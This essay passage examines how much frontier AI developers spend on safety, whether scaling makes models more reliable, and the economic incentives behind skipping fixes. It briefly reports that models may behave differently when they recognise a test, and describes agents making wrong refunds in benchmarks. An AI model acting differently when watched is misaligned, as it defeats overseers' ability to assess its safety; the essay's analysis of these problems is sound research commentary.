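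Anthropic's filing also provides a rough check on press figures. Epoch AI used The Information's figure of $4.1 billion for Anthropic's training costs in 2025. The leaked draft later put all compute and infrastructure costs that year at $7.3 billion, so training would have taken about 56%. The Tom's Hardware table implies that the share for training, research and internal use was about half in early 2025 and two thirds in early 2026, and 56% falls between the two. The categories don't match exactly, but the press figure was at least plausible.

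### OpenAI's promise of 20%

A developer can also announce in advance how much compute safety research will get. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date to its Superalignment team over the next four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, the same month Leike resigned and complained of a shortage of compute. Press reports based on unnamed insiders said that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share.

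These accounts agree, but outsiders have no records of chip use to check them against. Even with such records, the promise would be hard to check because OpenAI set no minimum for each year. In May 2024, it could have answered that it had three more years to catch up.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, superalignment's share of its compute would soon have fallen well below 20%, because the promise covered only compute "secured to date" in mid-2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute at that time, reserved 20 of them for superalignment, and tripled its total every year, in line with Epoch's estimate for spending. The reserved units would be about 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. The decline would be slower if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. A promise of 20% of each year's compute would have grown with the company and required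 far more compute.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a looser promise on the day of the listing. He wrote that the company would direct even more of its talent towards double- and triple-checking that its systems are safe. He did not specify a share of staff or compute, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company keeps the promise.

### What the companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

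The paper's breakdown of all generative-AI papers by type of institution adds up to 8,261, which is 1,178 fewer than the headline figure. That gap is exactly the number of safety and reliability papers. Either the breakdown leaves them out, in which case they would make up 12.5% of all the papers, or the headline figure counts them twice, in which case they would make up 14.3%.

The researchers took most papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and added those on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help identify papers on safety and reliability, and sorted these into eight categories such as alignment, testing and evaluation, and ethics and bias. A note beneath one chart names a different model, GPT-4o mini, for the sorting. They divided credit for joint work by author, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received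 half a paper. Counted this way, the companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities had 3,578.

By this count, companies devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did (16% against 12%). But the companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues count post-training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, as alignment.

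To find research on high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for keywords about medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucinations, copyright and a few other subjects. Only 67 company papers matched, compared with 217 university papers. That is 4% and 6% of each group's generative-AI papers, not just their safety papers. Many of the matching papers were not safety research, and in finance only 18% were.

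The breakdown by subject is better evidence of motives than the total. The companies wrote 24 papers on hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies, and the universities wrote 28. Relative to their total output, the companies wrote about accuracy twice as often. On misinformation they wrote 8 papers to the universities' 53, which is about a third as often relative to output. Customers who pay for code notice errors in it, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. This is the pattern to expect if companies follow their customers' interests, but the numbers are so small that a few more papers could change it noticeably.

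Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on both commercial incentives and a school of thought that gives priority to unlikely catastrophes caused by the model itself. A count of papers cannot show whether a company neglects misinformation because research on it brings in no money or because its researchers sincerely believe that losing control of AI is a worse danger.

The count also cannot show what companies research without publishing. If a company found a good way to reduce hallucinations and kept it secret, the count would be the same as if it had stopped working on the problem. Google DeepMind wrote 969 of the 1,527 company papers, while OpenAI wrote 64 and Anthropic 62, so the results for "companies" are largely results for Google. Publication seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that it may be withholding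 work to keep it from competitors.

Some published work is missing too. The researchers left out Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, the reports that accompany new models and describe tests and safeguards. They did not collect papers from Meta's website. The keywords for accuracy included "hallucinations" and "factual error", so the search could miss a paper about teaching models to abstain if it used other words.

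Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on output moderation and filtering in the database, although they describe content moderation as widely deployed. The shortage of papers is therefore poor evidence that companies do not use such methods. It is still a problem, because other developers and independent researchers cannot test or copy a method they have never seen.

### One budget, two safety shares

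Post-training makes a model both safer and easier to sell, so counting all of it as alignment is defensible but generous. Evaluations also serve both purposes. A test that finds errors in a model's medical answers can help engineers correct them and help the sales department decide whether to offer the model to hospitals.

The effect on a "safety share" can be large. Suppose that a developer spends $100 million on a new model, and that one accountant counts only work done specifically to prevent harm, while another counts everything that makes the answers safer or more dependable:

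| Item | Cost | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and the experiments that prepare it | $55 million | – | – |
| Cleaning the training data | $5 million | – | $5 million |
| Post-training for instructions and correct answers | $22 million | – | $22 million |
| Tests of ability and error rates | $10 million | – | $10 million |
| Refusal training and output filters | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
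| Research on controlling future models | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| **Safety share** | | **8%** | **45%** |

Both accountants added correctly, but the narrow count leaves out work that prevents many everyday errors, and the broad count includes work that the developer would have paid for anyway to make a product it could sell. A fairer method would count only the extra cost of safety. If the developer spent $10 million on tests, and would have spent $7 million of that anyway to check whether the model was ready for customers, then the other $3 million counts as safety spending. But this method requires knowing what the company would have done if its aims had been different, and even its managers may not know that.

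Some safety costs may not appear in the development budget. An output filter that checks every answer uses compute whenever a customer asks a question, so a company would naturally record that compute as a cost of serving customers. Other safety work is mostly reading, thinking and writing, and takes little compute. A team of 50 researchers could be important to a company and still barely add to its chip use, so figures for staff time would help measure this work.

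Comparisons over time are more informative than a single share if the company keeps the same definition, but the share and the amount can move in opposite directions. If a developer's total compute quadruples in a year and its safety compute doubles, the safety share falls by half. Critics can accurately cite the falling share, and the company can accurately cite the doubled amount.

OpenAI avoided part of this problem by promising compute to a specific field of research. If it had promised 20% of its compute to "safety" and used the broad count, it could have met the target with ordinary post-training and testing, without giving Leike's team any compute.

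## Does more scale make models more reliable by itself?

If larger models became reliable on their own, developers could answer their critics that spending on scale is also spending on reliability. The effect of scale is hard to test on commercial models, because developers usually change the training data, the post-training and the amount of reasoning along with the size. Comparing successive products shows whether models became more reliable, but not whether scale was the cause. To test that, researchers need models of different sizes trained in much the same way, and outsiders mostly have to use smaller, openly released ones.

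### Fewer questions avoided

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024) that larger models with more training to follow instructions avoided fewer questions and gave wrong answers that looked more plausible.

A model can become more accurate and still give more wrong answers. Suppose an older model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids answering 50 and gets 10 wrong. A newer one gets 65 right, avoids 5 and gets 30 wrong. Its accuracy is 25 points higher, but it gives three times as many wrong answers. The newer model is better for someone who checks every answer, but it may be worse for someone who acts on every answer without checking.

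Size was only part of the cause. Post-training also affects how readily a model answers, and developers have an incentive to train it to guess when accuracy tests give no credit for abstaining. The paper predates most of today's reasoning models, so it can't show how they behave.

### Princeton's twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether AI agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a booking system. The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

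The team used two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 tasks test a general assistant and may require it to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, where it talks to a simulated customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the team used only the other 26.

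Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, made some tool calls fail, and changed the format of dates and the names of data fields. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then used GPT-4o to search the transcripts for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount. This produced twelve measures, and the table groups most of them by what they test.

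| Measure | What it tests | Result in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | Low throughout, with no reliable gain on both benchmarks |
| Action consistency | Whether runs use the same actions in the same order | Similar actions, but in varying order |
| Resource consistency | Whether runs cost about the same | Large variation, especially on GAIA |
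| Fault and environment robustness | Whether the agent copes with failed tools and new data formats | Already near the maximum for most models |
| Prompt robustness | Whether a reworded request still works | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success | Noticeably better |
| Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures | Generally better on τ-bench, but flat or worse on GAIA |
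| Compliance | Whether the agent keeps to the rules | Far fewer violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide catastrophic failures by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but the overall reliability score rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. A February draft covering 14 models had already shown modest gains, according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, written by members of the team.

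This comparison probably makes the lag look worse than it is. Fault and environment robustness have little room to rise, so they slow the growth of the average. Outcome consistency can fall when a model improves. An agent that fails a task in all five runs scores 1.0 for consistency. If a newer version succeeds in three of the five, the score drops to 0.04, although the newer version is more useful.

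The same effect may partly explain another result. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency. The team attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. Both explanations may be true, but only the team's implies that scale itself reduces consistency.

A model with very high accuracy must also be consistent. If its average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.96 at 99% accuracy but only 0.04 at 60%, so a model that is right 60% of the time could be anywhere from almost entirely predictable to almost entirely erratic. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep designing harder tests.

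Harder tests matter less to a business that uses a model for one fixed job. If scaling raises accuracy on printed invoices from 90% to 99.9%, the model is now reliable at that job, even if it is still erratic at booking flights. Developers can therefore fairly claim that scale makes models reliable at some tasks, but that claim doesn't extend to the difficult new tasks they sell their latest models for.

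### Knowing when to ask for help

A person can work safely with an imperfect agent if its confidence shows which results need checking. Discrimination measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Calibration alone isn't enough. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks it failed.

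Princeton's results page *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a discrimination score of 0.567, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. An airline using the model could therefore not rely on its confidence ratings to find the cases that needed a second look. The model's outcome consistency is 0.795, which, with five runs per task, means that two runs of the same task ended differently about one time in eight.

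Most of the other models did no better on τ-bench. When the researchers set aside the answers with the lowest confidence, the rest were usually no more accurate than if they had set answers aside at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could pick out their failures, and only modestly well. On GAIA, most models had some of this ability, but newer models were not clearly better at it. GAIA may be harder because an open web search can go wrong in many ways, whereas τ-bench gives the agent a limited set of actions and a customer who may complain.

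Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a commentary that collects recent benchmark results, reports a similar weakness on Human-in-Loop-Bench, where models usually failed to get the information they lacked. The benchmark removes or garbles information that an agent needs for a programming or database task, and the agent has to notice and ask. Models solved about 75–89% of the tasks at least once in three attempts when they had complete information, but 4–24% when they had to ask. The best later score, by GPT-5.5, was about 29%.

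Calibration and compliance improved, but scale may not be the cause. Rabanser and colleagues think the pattern suggests that developers deliberately trained for these qualities, although they can't confirm it because companies keep their training methods secret. If they are right, the improvements are evidence that targeted mitigations work. Consistency and discrimination improved much less, perhaps because developers had not yet targeted them or because they are harder to improve.

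The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. The team set the models' randomness to zero where it could, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. GPT-4o judged safety, and its judgments can be wrong. When the team removed the flawed τ-bench tasks, almost every agent's predictability and safety improved, since agents no longer looked overconfident when their correct answers were marked wrong. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably, so the low consistency scores don't seem to come from bad answer keys.

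Serious failures still occur despite lower violation rates. Arachne Mag's reading of the study's charts is that GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity violations on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. A company that halves its agent's violation rate but gives the agent four times as many bookings will still have twice as many violations.

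### Half the time, or four times in five

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times in five. If the gap between them is large, the longest tasks a model can complete are a poor guide to what it can do reliably.

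METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. The two values are hard to compare because METR corrected its method that month, which cut recent models' results by up to 20%. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Values from an older set of tasks are hard to compare too, since changing the mix of tasks can change a model's horizon even when the model stays the same.

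The 80% horizon has also been growing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Newer models can thus complete longer tasks 80% of the time, which is a gain in reliability in one sense. But newer models differ from older ones in more than compute, so METR's measurements don't isolate the effect of scale any better than Princeton's.

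The gap in minutes is also a misleading measure of progress. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20. If both quadruple, to 400 and 80 minutes, the gap grows from 80 minutes to 320, even though the model has become more dependable on tasks of every length. The ratio stays at five to one, and it is a better measure of whether the 80% horizon is keeping up with the 50% horizon.

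Like an average score, an 80% horizon can't distinguish errors that cluster on the same tasks from errors that fall at random. Repeated attempts can. Some benchmarks now publish a score called pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. Arachne Mag lists two results that look very different:

- On TaxBench, a test of tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded in about 78% of single attempts and in all five attempts about 29% of the time. If it had a 78% chance on every task, the expected figure would be 0.78⁵, or 29%.
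- On τ-bench's banking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 37% of single attempts and in all four attempts about 21% of the time. Equal chances on every task would give only 2%.

The banking result is fairly good news for a bank, because more than half of the single-attempt success rate comes from tasks the model gets right every time. The bank could identify those tasks, give them to the model, and leave the rest to its staff. The TaxBench figures imply that every answer from the model would need checking. However, they match the equal-chance formula so closely that someone may have calculated the 29% from the average score instead of counting repeated successes.

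### Errors that follow errors

The most direct test of scale, and the one with the most pessimistic headline, is *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026). This July preprint compares models of different sizes within three open families: six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, two OLMo-3 models and three Llama 3 models. The models wrote long factual answers, including biographies, without the step-by-step reasoning mode. Anthropic's Claude then split each answer into separate claims and looked for evidence for each one, usually by searching the web.

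Chakrabarti fitted a line to the share of unsupported claims from the start of an answer to its end. For biographies by Qwen3 models, adding the fitted rise to the starting rate gives the rate at the end:

| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Unsupported at end | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 90.4% | 93.1% | 2.7 | 3% |
| 1.7 billion | 82.5% | 89.6% | 7.1 | 9% |
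| 4 billion | 56.6% | 80.9% | 24.3 | 43% |
| 8 billion | 40.6% | 58.3% | 17.7 | 44% |
| 14 billion | 21.7% | 36.9% | 15.2 | 70% |
| 32 billion | 20.3% | 42.6% | 22.3 | 110% |

The claim that larger models are less reliable depends on the last column. A reader who cares about true statements would choose the largest model over the smallest, even for the final sentence of a biography. The smallest model started with 90% of its claims unsupported, so its relative rise could not have exceeded about 11%. From 4 billion parameters upwards, the rise in percentage points shows no clear trend, and the relative rise grows with model size mainly because the starting rate falls.

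A second calculation in the preprint, which is less sensitive to this limit, measures how fast the odds of an unsupported claim increase during an answer. On a larger set of prompts covering 401 topics, the slope rose from 0.40 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.00 at 4 billion parameters, but only to 1.14 at 32 billion. Errors build up faster in the larger models than in the smallest one. The uncertainty ranges at 4 billion and 32 billion overlap, however, so the evidence for a further increase above 4 billion is weak.

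Chakrabarti also examined pairs of neighbouring claims. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time after a supported claim and 80% of the time after an unsupported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 29% and 50%. The larger model made fewer errors in both cases, but one error was a stronger sign that another would follow. The comparison used only answers that contained both kinds of claims, to reduce the influence of very obscure topics. Some influence surely remains, since a biography can move from a person's famous book to their little-known childhood.

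An intervention gives better evidence that the errors feed on one another. While a model wrote, a larger model from the same family calculated probabilities for each possible next token. Where the two models disagreed strongly, the experiment made unusually large disagreements less likely without changing the average disagreement. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% across six models. This suggests that many later errors depend on how the model chooses its words as well as on what it learned in training. But the correction relied on the larger model's probabilities, and the range comes from the best setting for each model. Chakrabarti describes the experiment as showing an upper limit on what such a correction could achieve, not a method ready for a product.

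Errors later in a chain were also harder to detect. Semantic entropy, a published detection method, samples several answers and treats disagreement in meaning as a warning. In four Qwen3 models, its signal was about 28–34% weaker for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a chain. There were nearly four times as many later errors as first ones, so a program that catches the first may miss many of the rest.

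The preprint has one author, Chakrabarti, and the largest model it tests has 32 billion parameters. No human spot-checked Claude's labels, although a separate statistical measure partly agreed with them. The experiments exclude reasoning chains and answers based on supplied documents, which are both common in commercial products. A frontier model that searches the web while it writes could correct an early mistake, or could find a page that repeats it. The preprint is a good reason to test long answers from large commercial models, but not to assume that those answers become less reliable as the models get larger.

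### Fewer errors, but harder to catch

Scale most clearly reduces errors caused by missing knowledge. Larger Qwen3 models generally made fewer unsupported claims, but the gains were uneven. On biographies, the overall share of supported claims fell from 67.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model to 65.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Run-to-run inconsistency and poor discrimination have persisted through two years of commercial progress. As models grow, they may more often give plausible wrong answers instead of abstaining, vary more between runs, and become more likely to follow one error with another, although they can still make fewer errors in total.

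A user's risk depends on how many of a model's errors go uncaught. Suppose an office gives an older model 1,000 documents. The model gets 100 wrong but marks 80 of those as doubtful, so staff catch them and 20 errors reach a customer. A larger model gets only 50 wrong but marks only 20 of those, so 30 errors reach a customer. The larger model makes half as many errors, but the office is worse off unless it pays for more checking.

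Whether putting scale first is neglect therefore depends on which fix a developer leaves out. The next model may make a fix redundant if the fix only supplies missing facts. Given the measurements, developers have much less reason to expect that a larger model alone will replace a fix that makes a model abstain, behave consistently or show which of its answers need checking.

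## Why would a company buy compute before it adopts a fix?

A company can have sound financial reasons to buy compute first, even if it knows that a larger model will not replace the fix. Economists and critics point to six. Compute brings a more predictable return than research, buyers can see its effect on test scores, and rivals cannot copy it. The harm from a missing fix falls largely on other people. Companies have promised years of payments for chips and need to use those chips. And a company that stops to add a fix may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

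Some of these reasons are better supported than others. Contracts document the promised payments, and company filings and testing records give indirect evidence about harm to others and about racing. The arguments about predictability, measurement and copying rest mainly on theory.

### A return that investors can forecast

Suppose a company has $100 million to invest. Buying more compute would almost certainly return about $130 million. A research project on hallucinations has a one-in-five chance of returning $800 million, and otherwise returns nothing. The research has a higher average return ($160 million), but it fails four times out of five, so a manager who reports to investors every quarter may well choose compute.

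Sutskever made the same point when he called scaling a low-risk investment. But scaling laws predict loss on text, not revenue. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic told investors that it could not guarantee any training run would succeed, and that a run can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars.

Investors still paid $83 a share for Anthropic, above the expected range of $70 to $78, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The price doesn't show why they wanted the shares. Anthropic's revenue was also rising fast, so they may have expected sales to keep growing, rather than relying on a scaling law.

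Large companies can also spread the risk of research. If a company pays for 20 independent projects with the odds above, the chance that all of them fail is about 1%. The risk of failure therefore explains caution better in a manager with one project than in a company that can afford 20.

A published fix is also less risky than new research, because someone has already shown that it works in at least one setting. Predictability is therefore a better explanation for why companies might fund little research into new fixes than for why they would ignore a tested one. A company still doesn't know whether the fix will work on its own model, but it can run a trial to find out.

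### Scores that buyers can compare

Buyers can tell a model that solves 80% of tasks from one that solves 90% by trying both on a few hundred. Rare failures are much harder to compare. Suppose one model makes a disastrous mistake on 1 task in 1,000 and another on 1 in 10,000. A buyer who tries each on 500 tasks has a 61% chance of seeing no disaster from the worse model and a 95% chance of seeing none from the better one. To be 95% confident that a model's rate is below 1 in 10,000, the buyer would need about 30,000 tasks without a disaster.

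*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs in which an employer can measure only part of the work. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a larger bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. In such cases, the employer can do better with a fixed wage than with a bonus.

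In AI, buyers are like the employer and the developer is like the employee. Suppose a developer has ten engineers. An engineer working on benchmark scores adds $3 million in value, and buyers pay for all of it. One working on rare failures adds $5 million, but buyers notice only a fifth of that and pay $1 million. So the developer puts all ten on benchmarks, and buyers get $30 million in value when they could have had $50 million.

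Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving the measured tasks to one employee and the unmeasured tasks to another. A safety team with its own guaranteed compute, such as the one OpenAI promised in 2023, is a similar arrangement, but it only helps if the company provides the compute it promised.

The theory is much weaker when buyers can observe failures for themselves. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If a model fails on 1 in 10,000 requests, a customer that sends it a million will encounter about 100 failures, although its staff still have to recognise them. Individual users see far fewer, but their impressions also affect sales. According to The New Republic, Anthropic told investors that people who try Claude on their own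 go on to promote it at work.

Sometimes the developer can't measure the failures either, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* quotes Anthropic calling this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A company that can't tell whether a fix worked will struggle to justify its cost.

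Rabanser and colleagues' results only partly fit the theory. Developers rarely advertise run-to-run consistency, calibration or rule-following. Consistency hardly improved, but calibration and rule-following did improve.

### What a rival can copy

Economists use the term "appropriability" for how much of an invention's benefit the inventor can keep. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that companies will invest too little in ideas that others can use without paying. Competitors can use a method for reducing hallucinations once its inventor publishes it, but they cannot use the chips in a data centre while another company is using them.

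Anthropic told investors that companies compete for compute. Financial Express reported that Anthropic competes for chips with much richer technology companies. Without enough compute, Anthropic may be unable to train competitive models, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

A company that owns a data centre still has to keep spending money to stay ahead, because rivals can match the models it trains there. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind closed ones, and no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

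Critics also need to separate inventing a fix from adopting one. If rivals can easily copy a fix, a company has less reason to pay for inventing it and more reason to keep it secret. But if a university has already paid for the research and published it, easy copying makes the fix cheaper to adopt. Easy copying would then lead to little research but quick adoption, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that companies leave published fixes unused. The complaint still applies when a company must do expensive work to adapt a method to a large model and rivals could then copy that work.

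### Harm that falls on others

A fix can prevent more harm than it costs and still lose money for the company. Suppose it costs $50 million and prevents $300 million of harm, of which the company would have borne $30 million through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. Leaving the fix out saves the company $20 million and costs everyone else $270 million.

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that some harm could affect people far beyond the company. It wrote that regular use of AI may affect mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour in ways nobody yet fully understands, and that some capabilities may be discovered only after release. It also warned that a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

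Lawsuits cannot make a company pay more than it owns. If shareholders would lose everything in a $2 trillion disaster, a $10 trillion disaster would cost them nothing extra, so they have no financial reason to pay for a fix that only reduces the damage from $10 trillion to $2 trillion. Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem. It applies to catastrophes, but it doesn't explain well why a company would tolerate everyday errors when it could easily afford to compensate the people harmed.

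Concern for reputation partly offsets this. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier developer's AI could turn the public and regulators against the whole industry. That gives each developer a reason to avoid accidents, but it also means rivals would bear part of the damage from one company's accident.

Anthropic's statements support the claim that outsiders bear some of the harm, but they don't establish how much. Whether a particular fix pays for itself depends on that share. The small differences that Strauss and colleagues found between research on accuracy and research on misinformation are consistent with the externality argument, but they don't measure the share either.

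### Chips that cost money even when idle

Developers book much of their computing capacity before they know how much customers will use, and Anthropic will owe many of its payments even if demand is lower than expected, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Even the lowest published total for Anthropic's commitments equals nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate.

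These contracts are very large, but their effect on fixes is less obvious. A payment that a company owes no matter what it does should not affect its next decision. If Anthropic delays a release by a month, it loses the same sales whether or not it paid for the chips in advance. The contracts matter mainly because a company that can't cover its payments from sales has to raise more money, and new investors may care more about growth than about a fix.

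A developer with spare chips could use some fixes at little extra cost, such as having a model answer each question three times and comparing the results. In 2026, however, Anthropic had less compute than its customers wanted, so every chip that ran safety tests was unavailable for research or paying customers.

Commitments to buy compute may put the most pressure on a company after it overestimates demand, when it has plenty of chips for extra checks but badly needs revenue. No frontier developer with public accounts has yet been in that position.

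### Two companies and one fix

Racing can stop a company from adding a fix it would add if it had no rivals. Suppose companies A and B each have a new model ready. Each can release it now or wait two months to add a fix that costs $20 million. A model without the fix causes $300 million of harm, and its maker pays $30 million of that. With no rival, either company would spend the $20 million to avoid paying $30 million.

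If both release at the same time, each earns $500 million before these costs. If one releases first, it earns $600 million and the other $400 million. After costs, the profits in millions of dollars are:

| | B releases now | B waits and adds the fix |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases now** | A 470, B 470 | A 570, B 380 |
| **A waits and adds the fix** | A 380, B 570 | A 480, B 480 |

Whether B releases now or waits, A earns $90 million more by releasing now than by waiting. B faces the same choice, so both release now and earn $470 million each, although each would have earned $480 million if both had waited. Other people bear $540 million of harm.

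Anything that makes early release more than $90 million less attractive changes the outcome:

- Under stricter liability, each company would pay for more of the harm its model causes. Once it pays more than $120 million of the $300 million, or 40%, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does.
- Under a joint rule, both companies would agree to wait and face a fine for releasing early. The fine has to be more than $90 million and the companies have to expect someone to collect it, since otherwise each would do better by breaking the agreement.
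- If customers paid at least $100 million more for a model with the fix, each company would wait without any outside pressure.

Companies that compete repeatedly can sometimes cooperate without a fine. Suppose A and B face this choice with every new model, and each permanently stops waiting once the other breaks the agreement. Breaking it brings a company $90 million now but costs it $10 million in every later round. So cooperation can last only if both companies value a dollar in the next round at 90 cents or more today. It could easily break down if one company expected to be far ahead, or bankrupt, within a few rounds.

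The example applies only to fixes that delay a release. If A could launch now and add an output filter next week, it would not lose its lead, and the $20 million fix would pay for itself. Racing therefore explains rushed testing, or skipping a slow change to training, better than it explains leaving out something a company can add later.

### Safety as a way to win or lose a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a much more extreme contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has an ability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team can therefore make up for lower ability by taking fewer precautions.

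The model also includes enmity, e. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins. If two teams know that one is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If it were any more careful, its rival could gain by cutting precautions further and overtaking it. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%.

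Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when cutting precautions matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about the teams' abilities can increase it too. For two teams with full enmity and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model gives a 50% risk of disaster if neither knows anyone's ability, including its own. If both know both abilities, the average risk is about 67%, because teams that know they are nearly level take almost no precautions. With five uninformed teams, the risk is 80%.

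These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has one prize, one winner, and no customers, courts or later rounds. Its most useful lesson for ordinary products is that a company's precautions may depend on the size of its lead.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield replied to the gloomier conclusions about racing. They agreed that competition can lead companies to invest too little in safety, but pointed out that customers, liability law and regulation also reward caution, and that companies can sometimes change the payoffs.

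They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four correspond to entries in the table. Companies are more likely to wait if they gain more when both wait (480), lose less by waiting alone (380), gain less by releasing first (570), or lose more when both rush (470). The fifth condition is trust that the other company will wait.

Trust doesn't help in the original example, because A makes more by releasing now even if it is certain that B will wait. But suppose A's early customers leave over its model's errors and don't go to B, so that releasing first earns A only $500 million before costs. A would then make $470 million by releasing first and $480 million by waiting alongside B, so it would wait if it trusted B to wait too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield therefore thought it important to correct the belief that AI development must be a race, because that belief destroys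 trust. They also recommended joint safety research and more outside oversight.

### How long outsiders get to test

If companies are racing, they should be reluctant to delay a release for outside testing. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, had Claude Opus 4.6 collect the published testing times and spot-checked the results. They include these:

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
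|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About 2.5 months (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than 1 week |
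| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

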